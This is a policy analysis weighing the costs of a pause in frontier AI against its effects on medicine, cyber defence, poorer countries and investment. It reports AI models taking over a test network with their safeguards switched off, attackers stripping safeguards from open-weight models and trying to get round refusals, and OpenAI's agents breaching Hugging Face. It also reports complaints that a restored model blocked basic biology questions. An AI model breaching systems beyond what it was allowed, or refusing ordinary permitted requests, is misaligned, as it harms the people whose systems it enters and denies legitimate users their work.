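Advocates of restraint can accept all of this and still defend a short pause. The general models that made these discoveries already exist and would keep working, though the public might benefit little if companies kept their strongest models to themselves. Gemini 3.1 Pro's draft suggests that better software can get much more out of the same model. Benefits to patients have so far come mostly from narrow software or from general models at least a year old, and new drugs still need years of trials. Similarly, in Korinek and Jones's growth model, faster research has almost no effect on output by 2030.

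Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to medicine. Lean can check a proof in hours, so little is lost when a model tries thousands of bad ideas, but exposing a bad idea in medicine may take years and many patients. Williams suggests that the ability to solve the hardest mathematical problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and coding, while OpenAI expects the same skills to help in biology, engineering and medicine. If Williams's doubt is right, a pause would hold back less medical progress than these proofs suggest, but the proofs would also be weaker evidence that the next models could do serious harm outside mathematics and software.

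## Would restraint leave defenders weaker than attackers?

A pause would delay economic growth and medical advances, and some opponents of restraint think it would also make security worse. They argue that criminals and hostile states would use every model they could get while law-abiding defenders waited for better ones. But a pause would make security worse only if it reduced the damage defenders can prevent by more than it reduced the damage attackers can do. Evidence that defenders would lose a useful tool doesn't show this, because attackers might lose an equally useful one.

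Much depends on who obeys the limit. If everyone does, attackers and defenders are both limited to existing models, and the argument is weak. The argument is much stronger if some states or criminal groups evade the limit and build better models than the defenders have. If a rule restricts the release of new models but not their development, the balance depends mainly on who gets access to them.

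### Finding flaws and repairing them

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it was withholding from the public for fear of misuse. These organisations maintain software that much of the internet depends on. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that in the first month they found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that several were finding bugs over ten times as fast as before. Anthropic soon extended access to about 150 more organisations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

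Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The newer model seems to have made a large difference, though Mozilla's staff may also have searched harder the second time. This is still some of the best evidence that defenders gain from newer models.

Repair was much slower. Anthropic also used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. The table shows how far work on the most serious flaws had progressed by 22 May.

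| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Estimated by Mythos Preview | 6,202 |
| Checked by security firms or Anthropic | 1,752 |
| Of those checked, real | 1,587 |
| Of those checked, real and as severe as estimated | 1,094 |
| Reported to the projects' maintainers | about 530 |
| Repaired | 75 |

The stages overlap a little, because some maintainers asked for reports of flaws that nobody had checked yet. Only 14 per cent of the reported flaws had been repaired, but it was still early, since maintainers normally get 90 days to repair a flaw. Repairs took two weeks on average. Several maintainers said they were short of people, and some asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

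Companies fixing their own code moved faster, patching more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with Claude Opus 4.7. That model was already generally available and would have stayed so during a pause. Repairs have also sped up since May. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most web servers, received patches for more than 1,000 flaws in October.

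A repair prevents harm only if an attacker would otherwise have found the flaw, so a pause that everyone obeyed would mostly prevent repairs that weren't needed yet. If a program has 100 flaws that existing models can find and 200 that only the next generation could, a pause leaves the 200 in place, but attackers can't use AI to find them either. Some of the 200 might still cause harm, because a skilled person could find them unaided or an intelligence agency might already know about them.

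### HAWK and the RSA records

AI can also find a weakness in a system before anyone depends on it. HAWK is a method for making digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or published a piece of software. A team including researchers at Leiden University designed it to withstand attacks from future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review.

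Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. The work took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Cryptographers measure key strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the attacker's work, so cutting 128 bits to 64 would make an attack about 18 billion billion times easier.

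HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). No working system used it, so the repair cost almost nothing. If the weakness had become known ten years after HAWK became a standard, companies might have had to replace it in millions of devices while attackers forged signatures.

People can find such weaknesses without AI, though. In 2022 Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke SIKE, another candidate for protection against quantum computers, about five years after its designers submitted it. Someone might eventually have broken HAWK too. On the same day as the HAWK result, Anthropic announced a second one, an improved attack on a deliberately weakened version of the widely used cipher AES. *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (2026) describes the two findings as very different in quality.

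The RSA records of September were more useful to attackers. RSA is an older encryption method that relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime factors of a very large number. Since 2020, the largest RSA challenge number publicly factored had been 829 bits long. According to PostQuantum.com, Eric Lu of Cognition reached 862 bits on 3 September with the company's Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic reached 896 bits on 19 September with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics chips. Weis said that many organisations with large fleets of these chips could now break 1,024-bit keys.

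By the usual estimate for the best known method, factoring an 896-bit number takes about seven times as much work as an 829-bit one, and a 1,024-bit number takes about 30 times as much as an 896-bit one. The 2,048-bit keys that are now the usual minimum would take a billion times as much work as 1,024-bit keys, so these records don't threaten them. More than a decade ago, standards bodies told users to abandon 1,024-bit keys. Anyone who still has one needs to replace it, and can do so without a better AI model.

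### What attackers could do, and what they do

On 1 December the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, published results for Zero Energy, its hardest simulated company network. The institute spent five months building and securing it, and the design followed many of the practices that security experts recommend. Earlier test networks had contained a deliberately planted way in, but this one did not. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

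| Model | Runs in which it took over the network | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) stresses that the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so the public could not expect the same results. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company might have noticed and stopped the intrusion.

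The failure of GPT-5.6 Sol matters most for judging a pause, because if training had stopped with that model, nobody would have had an AI that could do this, either to attack other networks or to test their own. Other tests also showed a large improvement. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the average success rate on one set of simulated attacks rose from 27 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol to 59 per cent with GPT-6 Astra.

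Developers can't easily improve general models without also making them better at attacking networks. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks this ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming skills and greater autonomy. A limit on general models would therefore restrain attack skills that a rule aimed only at hacking tools might miss.

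Real attackers are still using weaker AI. Martin reported on 3 November that experts had not yet seen attacks rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. The attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. The NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

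Most organisations therefore don't need frontier models to defend themselves against current attacks, and a pause would not have left them helpless this autumn. But Zero Energy followed many of the same good practices, and the newest models still compromised it every time. If attackers get models that capable, defenders may need more than good practice.

### Why attackers can use AI more freely

David Chismon, a senior NCSC official, thinks new models will help attackers more than defenders for now. In Martin (2026), *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, he explains that a successful attack gives a clear signal, which suits automated tools. Defence often has no such signal, and a defender's mistake can do as much damage as an attack. An AI agent that installs a faulty patch might cut a company's staff off from its network, so a person has to weigh each risky action.

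If Chismon is right, a stop to improving models would hold back attackers more than defenders, the opposite of what opponents of restraint claim. The effect could be large. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* cites an AISI estimate that the length of security task a frontier model can reliably complete had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a one-year pause would forgo a nearly sixfold increase in task length.

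The advantage may not last. A commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, compares AI with the automated hacking tools of the 2000s. Attackers used those tools, but serious defenders adopted them too, and they became part of routine security testing. The NCSC is planning AI agents that would find and fix weaknesses across government networks, according to The Record's *Britain plans to build autonomous AI 'Cyber Shield' to defend nation*. If such agents become reliable, a long pause would hurt defenders more than a short one, because they would have to wait longer to automate their work safely.

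### Repair time and catch-up time

Giving defenders a new model first helps only if they repair their systems before attackers get something similar. Open-weight models set a rough deadline, because anyone can run them and remove their safeguards. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that the best of them performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier, a smaller gap than the six to ten months seen in most of 2025. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model, but $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro.

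OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. If the gap held, an open-weight model would match it between March and June 2027. AISI warns that its tests don't show whether open models will match this year's large jumps as quickly. A rival company can also end a lead sooner. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview in AISI's tests the same month Anthropic began giving defenders early access, though OpenAI could still monitor its users.

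Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a simple way to compare the two speeds. Suppose that defenders have a constant chance each month of finishing their repairs, and attackers have a constant chance each month of getting an equivalent model. With no fixed release date, the formula reduces to this:

**chance that repair comes first = average catch-up time / (average catch-up time + average repair time)**

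If attackers take an average of 5.5 months to catch up, the middle of AISI's range, and defenders take an average of 4.8 months to make repairs, as Commey assumes, defenders have a 53 per cent chance of finishing first. Halving the repair time or doubling the catch-up time raises that chance to 70 per cent, so paying more people to fix open-source software could protect users as much as slowing the spread of models.

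These numbers are only illustrative. AISI compares release dates, but a state might steal a model much sooner, and a small criminal group might take longer to make use of one. The calculation would also change under a pause that everyone obeyed, because nobody would train the open-weight model that was going to catch up. Defenders with access to the best existing models could then keep their lead unless someone stole or published the weights.

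### When companies hold models back

Restricting the use of a model can hurt defenders even when they are its customers. After OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face's response team used AI to analyse more than 17,000 of the agents' recorded actions. Commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands, so the team finished the work by running GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, on its own computers. Commey points out that one case can't show how often this happens. The breach also shows a limit of rules that cover only releases, because the main model involved was a research model that OpenAI had never released.

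Commey's full model compares four ways a company can handle a powerful AI model it has already built. The company can keep the model under controlled access, give it to selected defenders before publishing it, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions. Three groups might use the model: sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers, and defenders scattered across many organisations. If the company withholds it, sophisticated attackers can look for a substitute, but opportunistic attackers mostly can't.

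The main version assumes that, under controlled access, sophisticated attackers get a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43 years. The chance that a group still has no substitute after one year is e^(−1 / average wait in years), or 39 per cent for these attackers and 50 per cent for defenders. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it therefore helps defenders more than sophisticated attackers. But it helps opportunistic attackers most, because almost none of them would otherwise have a substitute.

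To rank the four policies, Commey adds up each policy's other benefits, then subtracts the expected harm from attacks and a further loss for model weights that nobody can take back. The scores below are in arbitrary units, and scores closer to zero are better. The last column covers 2,048 combinations of assumptions.

| Policy | Score with the main assumptions | Share of combinations in which it is best |
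|---|---|---|
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, then publication | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

In the model, safeguards help because they deter many casual users, even though sophisticated attackers can remove them. Controlled access does best when opportunistic misuse is severe. It outperforms the alternatives in 38.2 per cent of the combinations with the most misuse, compared with 2.5 per cent of those with the least.

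Commey chose the assumptions to illustrate the argument and did not estimate them from data, so the shares are not probabilities. Widening the range of assumptions raises the share for controlled access to 32.3 per cent, and narrowing it lowers the share to 7.7 per cent. Nobody has measured how long different attackers take to find substitutes or how quickly defenders turn access into working protection.

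This is a good argument against withholding a finished model from most defenders for a long time, but a poor one against pausing training. It depends on the model already existing and attackers being able to get an equivalent, and they can't copy a model that nobody has built.

### Biological defence

Defence against pandemics and biological attacks depends less on frontier models. It relies mainly on early detection, vaccines, and checks on DNA orders to stop manufacturers from supplying dangerous sequences to the wrong people.

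Detection depends largely on how many samples laboratories sequence from sewage and clinics. Narrow software can flag unfamiliar genetic material, so money for sampling probably matters more than a better general model. Vaccine design can also be quick without frontier AI. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, but American regulators authorised it only 11 months later. Better models might help with a virus that nobody knows how to target, but trials and manufacturing would still take time.

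Narrow models have already helped improve checks on DNA orders. In 2025 Bruce Wittmann and colleagues reported in *Science* that AI tools for designing proteins had exposed a weakness in the software many manufacturers use to screen orders. They worked with its makers to fix it before publishing, and the updated software caught about 97 per cent of the sequences that worried them most. Existing general models could also help manufacturers check whether a customer is genuine.

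Frontier models may matter most for responding to an unfamiliar pathogen, but they might also help someone create one. Doctors can't vaccinate a population as fast as a company can patch its servers, so attackers would have longer to do harm. The case for holding back dangerous capabilities is therefore stronger in biology than in computer security.

### Would a pause give defenders time?

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* say they want the option of buying time partly so that security measures can be developed. A pause would stop new attack capabilities from appearing while defenders fixed the flaws that existing models can find.

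Suppose those models can find 1,000 serious flaws in a country's software, and defenders repair 50 a month. Without a pause, a new model arrives every six months and can find 400 more. The table shows how many flaws an attacker with the best available model could find.

| | Start | 6 months | 12 months | 18 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 1,000 | 700 | 400 | 100 | 0 |
| New models that don't speed up repair | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,200 | 1,300 | 1,400 |
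| New models that each speed up repair by half | 1,000 | 1,100 | 1,050 | 775 | 400 |

The pause does best over these two years, but its advantage shrinks if new models also speed up repair. In the last row, defenders clear the backlog shortly before the fourth new model arrives, when they are working more than three times as fast as at the start. Under the pause, they still repair only 50 flaws a month when training resumes and the next model reveals more. Unless they have hired more people or automated more of the work during the pause, it will mostly have postponed the problem.

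Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities* describes official guidance that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for fixing them. Some old devices will never receive a patch, however long a pause lasts. Attackers could keep building better software around existing models during a pause, and the autumn's attacks suggest that they have only begun to exploit those models.

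Evasion is a more serious problem. A group that trained a model in secret would gain no advantage until it surpassed the best existing one. A secret run as large as the biggest of 2025 would need about 1,600 H100 chips for two years, which is 100 times the number needed to reach the draft treaty's ceiling in that time. Inspectors would have a reasonable chance of finding that many. But if researchers kept making training three times as efficient each year, a run that began two years later could reach the same capability with about 180 chips, which would be much easier to hide.

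## Which countries would lose most from restraint?

How much each country would lose from a pause depends on how its people use AI now and how much more they could do with better models. Present use is easier to measure, and it closely follows income. Appel and colleagues reported in September 2025 that people in Singapore used Claude 4.6 times as much as their share of the world's working-age population would predict, and Canadians 2.9 times as much. The ratio was 0.36 for Indonesia, 0.27 for India and 0.2 for Nigeria. Use per working-age person was therefore 23 times as high in Singapore as in Nigeria.

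In January, Anthropic (2026) saw no sign that low-use countries were catching up. In March, Anthropic (2026) reported that they had fallen slightly further behind, even though use kept evening out across American states. *Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia led the newest edition of the index, from June, with more than six times its expected use.

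These figures cover only one company's product. Microsoft (2026) estimates the share of people who use any generative AI, and in May Microsoft (2026) published figures for the first quarter of the year:

| Period | Users in the Global North | Users in the Global South | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 points |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 points |
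| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 points |

The gap is widening in percentage points, but the number of users is growing at nearly the same rate in both groups. Microsoft's figures imply that about two-thirds of AI users already live in the Global South, because far more people live there. Microsoft starts from data on its own products and adjusts for differences in devices and internet access, so its estimates are probably least reliable where most people have only a phone.

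### Why rich countries may gain more

Generative AI mainly helps with office work, which is more common in rich countries. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries. The time AI saves is also worth more where wages are higher. If a $20 monthly subscription saves a worker ten hours, it is worth $400 to a firm that pays $40 an hour, but only $15 to a firm that pays $1.50, which would lose money on it. A cheaper model would be more useful to the second firm than a more capable one at the same price.

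In *The Global Impact of AI* (2025), Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues at the IMF used a model to estimate that AI could raise growth more than twice as much in advanced economies as in low-income countries. They also found that better preparation in poor countries would probably not close the whole gap. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) thinks AI could add around 2 percentage points to annual growth in Asia and the Pacific, but its 2025 report, *The Next Great Divergence*, warns that the gains could undo decades of catching up by poorer countries.

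These forecasts estimate how much countries would gain from AI, and a country that gains less usually has less to lose from a pause. In the earlier example of a rich economy, adoption reached 80 per cent, new models raised the share of work affected from 40 to 50 per cent, and a pause cost 1.6 per cent of output. Suppose that in a poor country adoption reaches only 30 per cent, and new models raise the share from 15 to 20 per cent. With the same 20 per cent saving, a pause would cost 0.3 per cent of output (0.3 × 0.05 × 0.2).

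If income per person is $50,000 in the rich country and $2,500 in the poor one, the losses are $800 and $7.50 a year. But a dollar matters far more to the poorer person. Under the British Treasury's method for comparing gains to rich and poor people, it would count about 49 times as much (20^1.3), so the poorer person's loss is equivalent to about $370. The rich country still loses more, but a somewhat stronger preference for helping the poor would reverse the result, as would a large enough effect on health, which output figures mostly leave out.

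Limited evidence suggests that students in the poorest countries might miss the next frontier model less than programmers in rich countries would. Anthropic found that its paying users chose Opus, then its most capable class of model, for 55 per cent of computing and mathematical tasks and 45 per cent of educational ones. People in the poorest countries use Claude for coursework more than people elsewhere do. But many early users in poor countries are programmers themselves, so the difference between rich and poor countries may be small.

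### Scarce doctors and teachers

Some opponents of restraint argue that poor countries would lose most because they have so few experts. An AI doctor, for example, would help someone who can't see a human doctor more than someone who can. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 doctors per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD.

Suppose existing AI gives the right diagnosis to 80 of every 100 patients, and the next model would do so for 90. In a village where people rely on a medicine seller who is right 40 times, the existing model helps 40 more patients and the next would help another 10. In a city where doctors are right 85 times, the existing model adds nothing on its own, and the next would help 5. If development paused, the village would lose twice as many correct diagnoses as the city, so opponents of a pause are right about the size of the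 loss. But the village would still get four-fifths of its possible gain from the existing model, which is much more accurate than the medicine seller.

### What trials have found

A randomised trial at Penda Health's clinics in Nairobi has now tested this argument more strictly than the earlier study that found fewer errors. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports the trial, which ran in 16 of the company's clinics between April and July 2025. The researchers assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training and do much of the work of doctors in Kenya, to work with or without an assistant based on GPT-4o. The officers saw 9,691 participating patients.

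Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients whose clinicians had the AI assistant and 2.0 per cent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the assistant prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, but the data were consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures to one more. Large benefits are therefore unlikely in clinics like these. The assistant improved treatment plans and patient notes, however. It cost about 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by 15 cents.

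Experts also reviewed 1,000 of the assistant's most serious warnings and judged 92 per cent of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only about 20 per cent of cases, and the experts thought 72 per cent of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow it were unjustified. Getting clinicians to follow good advice would probably help more than slightly improving it. But a newer model might notice illnesses that GPT-4o missed, and clinicians might trust it more. Penda's clinics are urban, private and well run, so the same assistant might do more in a rural public clinic.

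Results in education are more encouraging. In a World Bank study in Benin City, Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) tested AI tutoring with secondary school students. The students used Microsoft Copilot, then based on GPT-4, to practise English after school for six weeks, with teachers guiding them. Their English scores rose by 0.23 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, and students who already did well gained more. The comparison group had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from the teachers and the added practice.

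An experiment with small businesses showed a similar pattern. Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave Kenyan business owners an adviser on WhatsApp that used GPT-4, and on average it made no difference. Businesses that had been doing well improved by about 15 per cent, while weaker ones did about 8 per cent worse. AI advice may help only people who can tell good suggestions from bad ones.

Simpler AI can also work. Owen Henkel and colleagues (2024) tested Rori, a WhatsApp maths tutor that relies mainly on prewritten lessons, with about 1,000 pupils in Ghana. Using it for an hour a week over eight months raised scores by about 0.37 standard deviations. In 2025 India's agriculture ministry texted monsoon forecasts to 38 million farmers. The forecasts came from narrow weather models whose training took far less than 10²⁴ FLOP.

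| AI in use | Main result | Could developers have trained it under a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in Kenyan clinics | Better treatment plans, no clear change in patients' health | Almost certainly not |
| GPT-4 in Nigerian schools | English scores up 0.23 standard deviations | No, it took roughly 20 times as much |
| GPT-4 for Kenyan businesses | No average effect | No |
| Rori in Ghanaian schools | Maths scores up about 0.37 standard deviations | Yes |

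A cap in 2022 would have prevented three of these four trials, which counts against early restraint. A pause today would not directly affect any of them, as long as companies kept offering suitable models. None of the trials compared an older model with a newer one, so they can't show how much poor countries would lose without the next generation of models.

Anthropic (2026) describes uses of later models, though these are the company's own accounts, not trials. The World Health Organization's Africa office used Claude to write reports on an Ebola outbreak in under an hour instead of up to a day. In Burkina Faso, an aid team used it to turn clinic registers into digital dashboards, which showed that more than 6,000 women had come for prenatal care but only 1,762 had given birth with a health worker present. This is useful to know, but closing the gap probably takes midwives, transport and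 money.

### Power, connections and languages

Advocates of restraint can argue that better models would do little for people who can't use current ones. About 600 million people in sub-Saharan Africa have no electricity. The International Telecommunication Union estimated that 23 per cent of people in low-income countries used the internet in 2025, compared with 94 per cent in high-income ones. In a 2024 study for the International Labour Organization and the World Bank, Paweł Gmyrek and colleagues found that poor digital access was preventing the gains in nearly half of the Latin American jobs that AI could make more productive. With better access, the 17 million workers affected could benefit from existing models during a pause.

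AI can also help where internet connections are weak. Daniel Björkegren and colleagues (2025) studied teachers in Sierra Leone who asked a chatbot for help with their lessons. The average web search result used 3,107 times as much data as a chatbot's answer, because web pages contain images and code. The chatbot, which ran on a model that already existed, cost 87 per cent less overall than web search.

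Better language support is a stronger argument for new models. Microsoft attributes part of the recent rise in AI use in Asia to models that handle Asian languages better, with South Korea, Thailand and Japan making the largest gains. Speakers of Hausa or Quechua may still lack a model that works as well for them. But improving an existing model in one language takes much less computation than training a new one. Training a model with 70 billion weights on another 10 billion fragments of text would take about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP (6 × 70 billion × 10 billion), a twenty-fifth of the further training that the draft treaty would allow. For many languages, collecting enough text and speech is harder than doing the training.

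### Cheap phones

Building AI without restraint also hurts poorer buyers. Data centres use the same kinds of memory chips as phones, and their demand has made those chips scarce. Gangwar (2026) reports in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* that agreements to supply AI now take about half of memory-making capacity. The market researcher IDC expects manufacturers to ship about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, down from 533 million in 2025. GeekRadar's *IDC cuts its 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by about 105 million* (2026) puts IDC's previous 2027 forecast at 285 million.

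For many people in poor countries, a cheap phone is the only way to use AI, and sales of the cheapest phones are falling fastest. Popal, Jeronimo and Reith (2026), in *Smartphone Shipments Set for Record 16.7% Drop in 2026*, report that sales of phones under $100 fell by almost 60 per cent in the second quarter, while Apple's shipments were barely falling. They expected shipments to emerging markets to drop by more than 20 per cent this year.

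The drop of 353 million overstates how many people will go without a phone, because some phones that cost $180 will now cost $230, and some buyers will keep an old phone or buy a used one. IDC expects total shipments to fall by about 314 million over the same two years, which is still a quarter of the market.

A pause in training might not bring cheap phones back, because companies could use the memory to serve existing models instead. A limit on new data centres would free more memory, but it would also slow the spread of useful AI services in poor countries. The shortage is still a harm of unrestrained AI development, so estimates of the benefit forgone under restraint should subtract it.

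### Countries that build frontier models and countries that don't

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so their shareholders and employees would bear most of the lost profits. Taiwan and South Korea would sell fewer chips, and the Netherlands would sell fewer of the machines that make them. Most other countries would lose access to better models without losing much profit.

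Some of these countries may lose access even without a pause. When Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview, it decided who could find the flaws in their software first. A bank in Dhaka may run the same software as a bank in New York, but neither Bangladesh's government nor its voters have any say in such a decision.

The draft treaty would stop countries without frontier companies from ever building a frontier model of their own, although a pause could help them catch up, because the best models would stop improving. Existing models above the ceiling would keep running, mostly under the control of American and Chinese companies, and only the United States and China could veto exceptions. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 divided countries in a similar way. Five countries kept their weapons, and the others gave up the right to build them in return for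 help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of eventual disarmament. Many of those others still complain that the five have not kept that promise.

Countries that build no frontier models also share the danger. If a catastrophe would destroy the same fraction of every country's output, a pause has to reduce the probability of catastrophe more than five times as much to be justified for the rich country that forgoes 1.6 per cent as for the poor country that forgoes 0.3 per cent. On those numbers, poor countries have the most reason to want restraint. In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly set up a scientific panel and a global dialogue on AI in which every member state can take part, but neither can impose rules on developers.

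### Sharing the benefits

An agreement could compensate the countries that lose out. In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (2025), Claire Dennis and colleagues describe three ways to do this: sharing resources such as chips and data, giving access to AI systems, and sharing the money those systems earn. During a pause, access to existing models would probably be the easiest to provide, because the models are already built. The pause might reduce the profits available to share. Under another proposal, the "windfall clause", companies would promise in advance to give away part of any profits large enough to be a noticeable fraction of world output. A pause would delay such profits.

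Cullen O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes that countries regulate their own frontier AI, share its benefits widely, and stop outsiders from undercutting them. Sharing the benefits would give poorer countries a reason to help enforce the limits, but they would be right to ask for firm commitments. The International Atomic Energy Agency's main fund for helping countries use nuclear technology peacefully has only about €100 million a year for well over 100 countries.

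Access to open-weight models doesn't depend on anyone's promises. Once a government or university has the weights, no foreign company can raise the price or withdraw the model, though running it still requires chips. These models can also be very cheap to run, as the British security tests showed. But anyone can remove their safeguards, so publishing the weights of the best existing models would help poor countries while giving up much of the safety that a pause was meant to provide.

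The best open-weight models are Chinese, so China's export rules matter a great deal here. In October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would restrict the overseas deployment of some models but not their use through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, so existing open-weight models would be unaffected. New open-source exports would get simpler licensing, and the effect on future open-weight models depends on how readily officials grant the licences. If officials refused, a poor country would lose about as much as it would from a pause, while Chinese developers could continue their work.

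### Measuring the loss by country

Nearly all country-level data measure how much people use AI today, which is weak evidence of what they would lose without the next model. The closest evidence is Anthropic's (2026) survey of about 9,700 Claude users. Users in high-income countries put the share of their work that AI could already do about 10 percentage points lower than users in poorer countries did, but both groups expected that share to grow by about the same amount over the next year. If they are right, a one-year pause would take a similar share of new uses from each group. The survey covered only regular Claude users, nearly a third of whom have computing or mathematical jobs, so its results may not apply to workers such as farmers or nurses.

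Better evidence would be fairly cheap to collect. AI companies could publish how often people in each country choose the newest models when older ones are available. Economists could ask users in Lagos and London how much money they would want to switch to last year's model. Hospitals and schools could run trials like the one in Nairobi with three groups: no AI, a model from 2024 and the newest model. If the newest model clearly beat the old one in rural clinics but not in rich hospitals, that would be strong evidence that poor countries have the most to lose from a pause.

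## What did the slowdowns of 2026 cost, and what would a long pause do to investment?

In 2026 the US government briefly cut off users' access to two of the best AI models, and OpenAI and Anthropic each delayed training new ones. These small tests of restraint seem to have done little damage. A pause of several years would hurt the economy more, partly because investors have bet trillions of dollars on AI continuing to improve.

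### The June withdrawal

On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to cut off every foreign national from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, its most powerful models. The order covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, so the company disabled both models for all customers (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026). Its other models stayed available.

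Officials feared that attackers could get around the safeguards that make Fable 5 refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had seen found only a few minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The controls ended on 30 June and Fable 5 returned on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*), so the public went without it for about 19 days. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity to the government (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

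Users probably lost little, because they could switch to Anthropic's older models or a rival's. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports, however, that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. A programmer who was 10 per cent more productive with Fable 5 than with the next-best model would have lost just over a day's work across the 12 weekdays of the outage. All generative AI was worth roughly $172 billion a year to American consumers in early 2026, or about $9 billion over 19 days. Losing one company's newest models would have removed only a small part of that.

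The damage to Anthropic's business also seems to have been limited, and its share sale went ahead in November. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company warned in its prospectus that similar orders could seriously harm its reputation. The company warned of "material revenue losses" only in connection with an earlier dispute, in which the president told federal agencies to stop using its models and the Department of Defense labelled it a supply-chain risk.

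Some harms outlasted the outage. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports user complaints that the restored Fable 5 blocked basic biology questions and restricted coding more than before. Anthropic passed some routine coding tasks to an older model while it tried to better distinguish misuse from legitimate requests. The shutdown also made European and Canadian leaders fear that Washington could suddenly cut off projects that relied on American AI, as Martindale (2026) reports in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. If allies come to trust American promises less, an international agreement to slow AI will be harder to reach.

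A pause on training wouldn't cause this kind of sudden disruption, because people would keep the tools they already use. The losses would start small and grow, so even a complete record of June's losses would be little help in estimating the effect of a long pause.

### Delays to training

OpenAI halted model training after its agents breached Hugging Face in July. Customers could still use its existing models, and the company launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November, though the halt may have delayed it.

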